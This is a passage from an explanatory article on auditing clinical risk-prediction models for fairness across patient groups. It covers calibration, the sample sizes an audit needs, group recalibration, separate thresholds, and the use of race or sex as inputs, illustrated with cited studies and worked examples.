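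In simulations with 1,000 patients, the calibration tree made a split in 4.8% of runs when the model had no errors, close to the intended false-alarm rate of 5%, and in 94% of runs when the miscalibration was large. But the simulation settings imply that about 16% of patients had the outcome, so each run had roughly four times as many events as L. The tree would probably detect miscalibration less often in a group like L.

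Neher and Wolfson also examined six models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from 30,510 patients in a trial in the early 1990s. Overall calibration was generally good, and the AUROCs were between 0.78 and 0.82. The trees still found large groups with errors in opposite directions. One model underestimated risk in a group of 5,013 patients outside the United States and overestimated it in a group of 5,993 patients in the United States. Both groups were also defined by several other characteristics.

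Many of these patterns recurred in patients the researchers had set aside. The researchers still describe the findings as exploratory, because choosing groups for their large errors exaggerates those errors when they are measured in the same data. An audit can then apply the six-step procedure to a group found this way, preferably using new data.

### How many patients an audit needs

The number of patients with the outcome limits the precision of a TPR. The table shows approximate 95% intervals for an audit of 1,000 patients each from H and L, where the scores in L are inflated.

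| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TPR in L | 71.4% | 58% to 85% |
| TPR gap between L and H | 0 points | −17 to +17 points |
| Observed risk in L at a score of 8% | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Observed events divided by expected events in L | 0.63 | 0.46 to 0.84 |
| Fall in L's TPR after recalibration | 36 points | 21 to 50 points |

An audit of this size can't establish that the true positive rates are equal, because a gap of 15 percentage points in either direction would also fit the data. It can't even rule out that a score of 8% is correct for patients near the threshold. The ratio of observed to predicted events gives much clearer evidence of miscalibration, because it draws on all 1,000 patients. If too few patients are near the threshold, an auditor may have to rely on this ratio and on a smooth calibration curve, which assumes that errors at nearby scores are similar.

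The fall in TPR is also easy to detect, because the comparison uses the same 42 patients before and after recalibration. But the interval in the table is calculated as if the auditor knew the right correction, when in practice the correction is an estimate. Van Calster and colleagues calculated their intervals for ADNEX by bootstrapping, which means repeating the analysis on many random resamples of the patients. An auditor can include the correction's uncertainty in the interval by repeating the recalibration in every resample.

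To narrow the interval for L's TPR to 5 points either side, an auditor would need about 310 patients with an event, which means about 7,500 people from L. Measuring the risk at a score of 8% to within 1 point would take about 1,800 people with that score, which means about 6,000 people from L. Van Calster and colleagues mention an older recommendation of at least 100 to 200 events, and even 100 events would require about 2,400 people from L. They also point to newer formulas for specific models.

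### What current guidance asks for

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (2026), Matos and colleagues identified 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. Of these metrics, 33 depend on a decision threshold, only 19 were designed for health care, and just one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical utility. The table gives their advice on the metrics most relevant here.

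| Metric | Advice | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Inadvisable | Combines two error rates in one metric |
| Gaps in TPR and FPR | Use with caution | Report both, if they are relevant |
| Difference in AUROC | Recommended | Pair it with a calibration metric |
| Differences in calibration | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a measure of ranking |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | Needs a clear clinical rationale |

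They object to equalized odds mainly because a single metric for two error rates is hard to interpret and researchers have no clear way to combine the two, not because it depends on incidence. An auditor could meet this objection by reporting the TPR and FPR gaps separately, but in the running example this would not reveal the unequal implied thresholds.

Matos and colleagues also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics and have largely ignored how many patients a fairness analysis needs. They want future work to set a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equal statistics regardless of the consequences.

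In their general guidance on prediction models, Van Calster and colleagues recommend four things for every evaluation: the AUROC, a smooth calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores of patients with and without the outcome. Reporting all four for each group would reveal most of what the six-step procedure looks for. They treat the TPR and FPR as optional because a model with wrong scores can do better on such measures than one with correct scores. When they recalibrated ADNEX, its calibration improved but summary measures such as the share of correct classifications got worse.

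Researchers who publish a prediction model can follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting such studies. According to Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues, 11 of its 27 items involve considering the effect on underserved groups. But Matos and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI and two similar guidelines address fairness with "minimal specificity", so developers who follow them still have to decide which measures to report.

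Many studies do not do this kind of audit. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a review of 84 studies of decision-support tools for surgery, and only five of them reported any analysis of equity.

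## What should be changed when a model is miscalibrated for one group?

Suppose an audit finds that the scores in L are 60% too high. The hospital could recalibrate the scores, move L's threshold, or improve the model's inputs and data. The table shows how several changes would affect L. H's TPR stays at 71.4% and its FPR at 37.1% throughout. The new test would split L's 300 patients at 5% risk into 60 at 17% and 240 at 2%.

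| Change | Scores in L | Implied threshold in L | TPR in L | FPR in L | Net benefit per 1,000 in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% too high | 4.7% | 71.4% | 38.6% | 0 |
| Recalibrate L, keep the 7.5% threshold | Correct | 7.5% | 35.7% | 8.9% | 8.1 |
| Keep the scores, raise L's threshold to 12% | 60% too high | 7.5% | 35.7% | 8.9% | 8.1 |
| Recalibrate L, lower its threshold to 4.7% | Correct | 4.7% | 71.4% | 38.6% | 0 |
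| Recalibrate L and add the new test | Correct | 7.5% | 60.0% | 14.1% | 14.3 |

A separate threshold of 12% for L compensates for its inflated scores, so doctors start treating both groups at the same true risk. If the scores are correct, a 4.7% threshold for L equalizes the TPRs, but doctors then start treating L at a lower true risk than H.

Raising the threshold to 12% leads to the same prescriptions as recalibration, but the doctor still sees the wrong risk. A patient in L with a 5% risk would still hear that it was 8%. For some models, the number matters more than the flag. *KAISEN* gives the example of scores for death in hospital, which intensive care teams use when they discuss the goals of care with families.

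### How group recalibration works

The usual method, called Platt scaling, is the logistic recalibration from the previous section, with a separate curve for each group:

log-odds of the corrected score = a + b × log-odds of the score

The log-odds of a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)], and each group has its own a and b.

1. Take recent patients from each group with known outcomes, and set some of them aside for testing.
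2. Convert each score to log-odds. A score of 8% becomes −2.44.
3. In each group, fit a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds. In L this gives a = −0.63 and b = 0.95, and in H it gives a = 0 and b = 1.
4. Apply the formula to new patients. For a score of 8% in L, −0.63 + 0.95 × (−2.44) = −2.95, which corresponds to a risk of 5%.
5. Repeat the audit on the patients set aside.

Patients in a group stay in the same order as long as b is positive. If a group has few events, an analyst can fix b at 1 and estimate only a. For group L, this gives a = −0.52 and corrected scores of 1.9%, 4.9% and 15.8%. Group L had only 42 events, so the 95% interval for a runs from about −0.84 to −0.21, but every value in that range leads to the same treatment decisions.

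### When the correction reopens a gap

Recalibration halves the TPR in L, so the TPR gap is now 35.7 points, where the earlier audit showed none. Group recalibration also widened FNR differences at the 7.5% threshold in the six-cohort heart-disease experiment. People who relied on the earlier audit, such as an ethics committee or the doctors who use the score, could easily conclude that the correction has harmed L.

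The hospital should send the committee an amended audit with the new scores. The audit should explain that the old error rates were accurate but matched across the two groups only because the model overstated risk in L, and that doctors had been starting treatment at a true risk of 4.7% in L and 7.5% in H. It should also report that 300 of every 1,000 patients in L lose their statin recommendation under the new scores, and that about 15 of those 300 would have a heart attack or stroke without treatment. If the committee approved the model because its error rates were equal, it needs to decide again, since they no longer are.

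Patients who already take the drug should hear about the new estimate from their doctor before anyone stops the prescription. If the model had understated risk instead, the hospital would also need to find the patients who had missed treatment.

### Thresholds that equalize the error rates

*KAISEN* compared group recalibration with separate thresholds on synthetic data for 16 diseases. It ran the comparison three times per disease, generating 12,000 patients each time, for a total of 48 runs. It grouped patients by type of health insurance and measured the equalized odds gap as the largest difference in TPR or FPR between any two groups. It then chose thresholds that minimized this gap without reducing overall accuracy by more than 4%.

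| | Original model | Group recalibration | Group recalibration, then separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average equalized odds gap | 0.509 | 0.518 | 0.224 |
| Runs in which the gap shrank | | 19 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Average calibration error | 0.064 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Runs in which calibration improved | | 33 of 48 | 33 of 48 |

Recalibration widened the gap in 28 runs and left it unchanged in one. Its average effect was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that recalibration can move a group's TPR and FPR in opposite directions. A correction that preserves the order of patients cannot do this at a fixed threshold, but it can still widen the gap between two groups by changing one group's rates more than the other's.

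The thresholds did not change the scores, so the calibration error is the same as after recalibration alone. They closed more than half of the gap by flagging patients in different groups at different scores. The accuracy limit does not show whether patients gained from this. Because the patients are synthetic, the results describe how the methods behave on data from this generator and are not proof of anything about real patients.

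### One correction for everyone

A hospital that wants to avoid group-specific formulas might recalibrate all its scores together. Ghazalbash, Zargoush and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, tried this on Ontario records of 1.3 million people aged 65 and over. Their model predicted which patients would stay in hospital after they no longer needed acute care.

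The original scores were far too high, with a calibration intercept of −2.26 where zero is ideal. This is probably because the researchers balanced the training sample between patients with and without a delay, although only 8.9% of admissions had one. A half-and-half sample would raise the predicted log-odds by about 2.3, which is close to the size of the intercept. A single Platt correction applied to all patients brought the intercept to 0.31.

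However, the correction widened the relative differences in calibration between groups. Ghazalbash and colleagues divided one group's calibration error by another's, so a ratio of 1 means equal errors. This ratio can move further from 1 even when both groups' errors fall. For example, if the errors fell from 33 and 30 points to 3 and 2 points, the ratio would rise from 1.1 to 1.5, although the difference would shrink from 3 points to 1.

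The researchers then fitted separate corrections by sex, by rural or urban residence, and by residential instability, a measure of how many people in an area live alone or rent. Corrections by residential instability worked best overall. They brought the ratio for sex to 0.975, but the ratios for the other two groupings stayed between 1.21 and 1.36. Corrections by sex did well for sex and less well for residential instability. A hospital that recalibrates for one set of groups therefore has to recheck the others. The researchers did not report TPRs or FPRs by group, so readers cannot tell whether any of these corrections opened an error-rate gap.

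### Collecting more data

Better data can improve both calibration and ranking, but adding data can also make a model less accurate for some groups. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained intensive care models on 1,000 patients from one US hospital, then added 1,000 from another, and repeated this across 12 hospitals. At one of them, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy for white and Black patients but reduced it for patients in the "other" category. Raising a group's share of the training data did not reliably help that group.

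They also recalibrated the models using 200 held-out patients. The table shows the average change in accuracy for the best and worst choices of additional hospital.

| | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best choice | +4.2% | +6.1% | +2.3% |
| Best choice, recalibrated | +3.4% | +8.7% | +2.8% |
| Worst choice | −4.1% | −3.4% | −3.4% |
| Worst choice, recalibrated | −5.9% | −13.0% | +1.2% |

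Tan and colleagues conclude that recalibration alone does not guarantee improvement and that it generally works best with carefully chosen data. The figures support the first conclusion better than the second. Recalibration helped white patients in both rows, but when the hospital was poorly chosen, it made results for "other" patients much worse.

This is weak evidence against group recalibration. The researchers fitted one curve for all patients, and a sample of 200 would often have included only about ten from the "other" category. They also judged the result by accuracy, which treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. In H, using correct scores with a 7.5% threshold is 63.6% accurate, while treating nobody would be 91.6% accurate.

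How to spend a limited data budget depends on why the model fails. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues advise collecting extra data from a group if its risk factors relate to the outcome differently than in other groups. If the relationship is similar in every group, data from whichever group is cheapest to study can help everyone.

### Finding the cause first

Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Against reflexive recalibration*, object to correcting scores before anyone knows why they are wrong. In their example, a cancer recurrence model from Hospital A is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals grade tumours differently. If B is about to adopt A's grading, a model recalibrated to B's old records would soon be miscalibrated there again.

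Researchers found that the Framingham heart-disease model overestimated risk for Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and recalibrated it without discussing why. By contrast, a study of prostate cancer models traced some of the miscalibration to differences in how family history was recorded. A research trial had recorded it for every participant, but clinics tended to note it only when a relative's cancer was serious, so a recorded family history meant a higher risk in the clinic data. Other hospitals can use that finding without doing a new study.

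The same calibration curve in L could have several causes, and recalibration would be right for only some of them.

| Why L has fewer recorded events than the scores predict | Effect of recalibration | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| L has a lower risk for reasons the model does not measure | Corrects the scores on average | Recalibrate, or add the missing predictor |
| More patients in L already take statins | Makes untreated patients' scores too low | Estimate the risk without treatment |
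| Hospitals miss some of L's events | Makes correct scores too low | Repair the records |
| L's clinics measure blood pressure differently | Works until the clinics change their method | Standardize the measurement |

Suppose hospitals fail to record three in eight of L's heart attacks and strokes, but the scores of 3.2%, 8% and 24% are correct. The calibration curve would look the same as if the scores were 60% too high. Recalibration would then take the statin away from 300 people with a true risk of 8%, and 24 of them would have a heart attack or stroke without the drug.

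Swaminathan and colleagues want investigators to look for the cause of the miscalibration before deciding whether to recalibrate, change the inputs or leave the model alone. They accept that this takes expertise and data that a hospital may lack, but argue that even a partial explanation helps. During the investigation, however, doctors continue to base L's treatment on the wrong risk. A hospital that has ruled out missing events and differences in treatment could reasonably recalibrate while it looks for the remaining cause.

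According to their paper, changing the intercept for one population is equivalent to adding a coefficient for race. Recalibrating by race therefore needs the same justification as using race as a model input.

### Race and sex as inputs

The argument for including race is that omitting it can bias scores in predictable directions. In the diabetes data of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, a model without race or ethnicity estimates a 1.15% risk for a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5. The true risk is close to 2%, so the patient misses a worthwhile test at the 1.5% threshold. The model estimates a 1.9% risk for a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5, whose true risk is 1.3%. Overall, about 9% of white patients would have a test whose drawbacks outweigh its expected benefit.

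Critics object to what asking about a patient's race implies and to how doctors ask. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to guess or ask whether a patient was "Black, White, or other" to complete a heart-risk assessment. Other common objections are that race is a social category, that using it may perpetuate inequities, and that using it offends many people. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), a welfare economics paper, replies that a social category can still predict illness and that researchers have seldom measured how removing race affects the disparities that worry critics.

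In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) measured how much it matters whether a risk model includes race. They averaged out race in established US models for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer to produce versions without it.

| | Cardiovascular disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same recommendation either way | 98% | 97% | 95% |
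| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 people | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Gain from including race, per 10,000 people | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

The versions without race were substantially miscalibrated, but few people were close enough to a threshold for this to change their treatment, and those who were had little to gain or lose. No racial or ethnic group gained more than 17 units per 10,000 people. Removing race appears to matter more in the diabetes model, partly because age and body mass index were the only predictors left.

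The gains were larger when treatment was scarce. If only people with a risk above 12% could get statins, including race would add about 80 units per 10,000 to a baseline of 533 for Black patients. Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were correct and that treatment helps every group equally. They also could not retrain the models with other predictors in place of race, and doing so might have reduced the miscalibration.

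Adding race to a model can widen error-rate gaps, as recalibrating L does. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained two models on 376,211 emergency visits in Boston.

| | Admission rate | TPR without race | TPR with race | FPR without race | FPR with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% | 17.1% | 17.9% |
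| Black | 28.6% | 53.5% | 43.2% | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.1% | 5.8% |

The TPR gap between white and Black patients grew from 11 to 22 points, while overall accuracy and AUROC hardly changed. Both models were generally well calibrated. Licoppe and colleagues warn that the model with race may underestimate how many Black and Hispanic patients need admission. This can't be checked with their data, which record whether doctors admitted patients, not whether patients needed admission. If doctors had admitted too few Black patients, a model with race would learn that pattern and still look calibrated. The researchers suggest that race may be better suited to auditing a model than to making its predictions.

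Poor records can also be a reason to include race in a model. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* describes research on family history, which health records may capture less well for some racial groups. If relatives' diagnoses are often missing for Black patients, a blank entry is weaker evidence of low risk for them, and a model that includes race as an input can account for that.

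The statistical argument for including sex is the same as for including race. The objections to including sex are weaker in practice, and PREVENT uses sex but not race. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that US law often holds the explicit use of race to a standard that is very hard to meet.

Developers can sometimes replace race with the factors it stands in for. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested this for lung function. In UK Biobank, adding race to an equation that already used height cut the average error for Black people by 47%. Once the equation also included sitting height, waist circumference and immigration status, adding race cut the error by only 25%. In a US survey, adding race cut the error by 30% when the equation used height, by 1% when it also included the body measurements, and by 11% when it included immigration status as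 well. The added predictors therefore accounted for much of the improvement that came from including race, but not all of it. Better predictors can also narrow an error-rate gap without much effect on patients, as Anderson and colleagues found for UTICalc.
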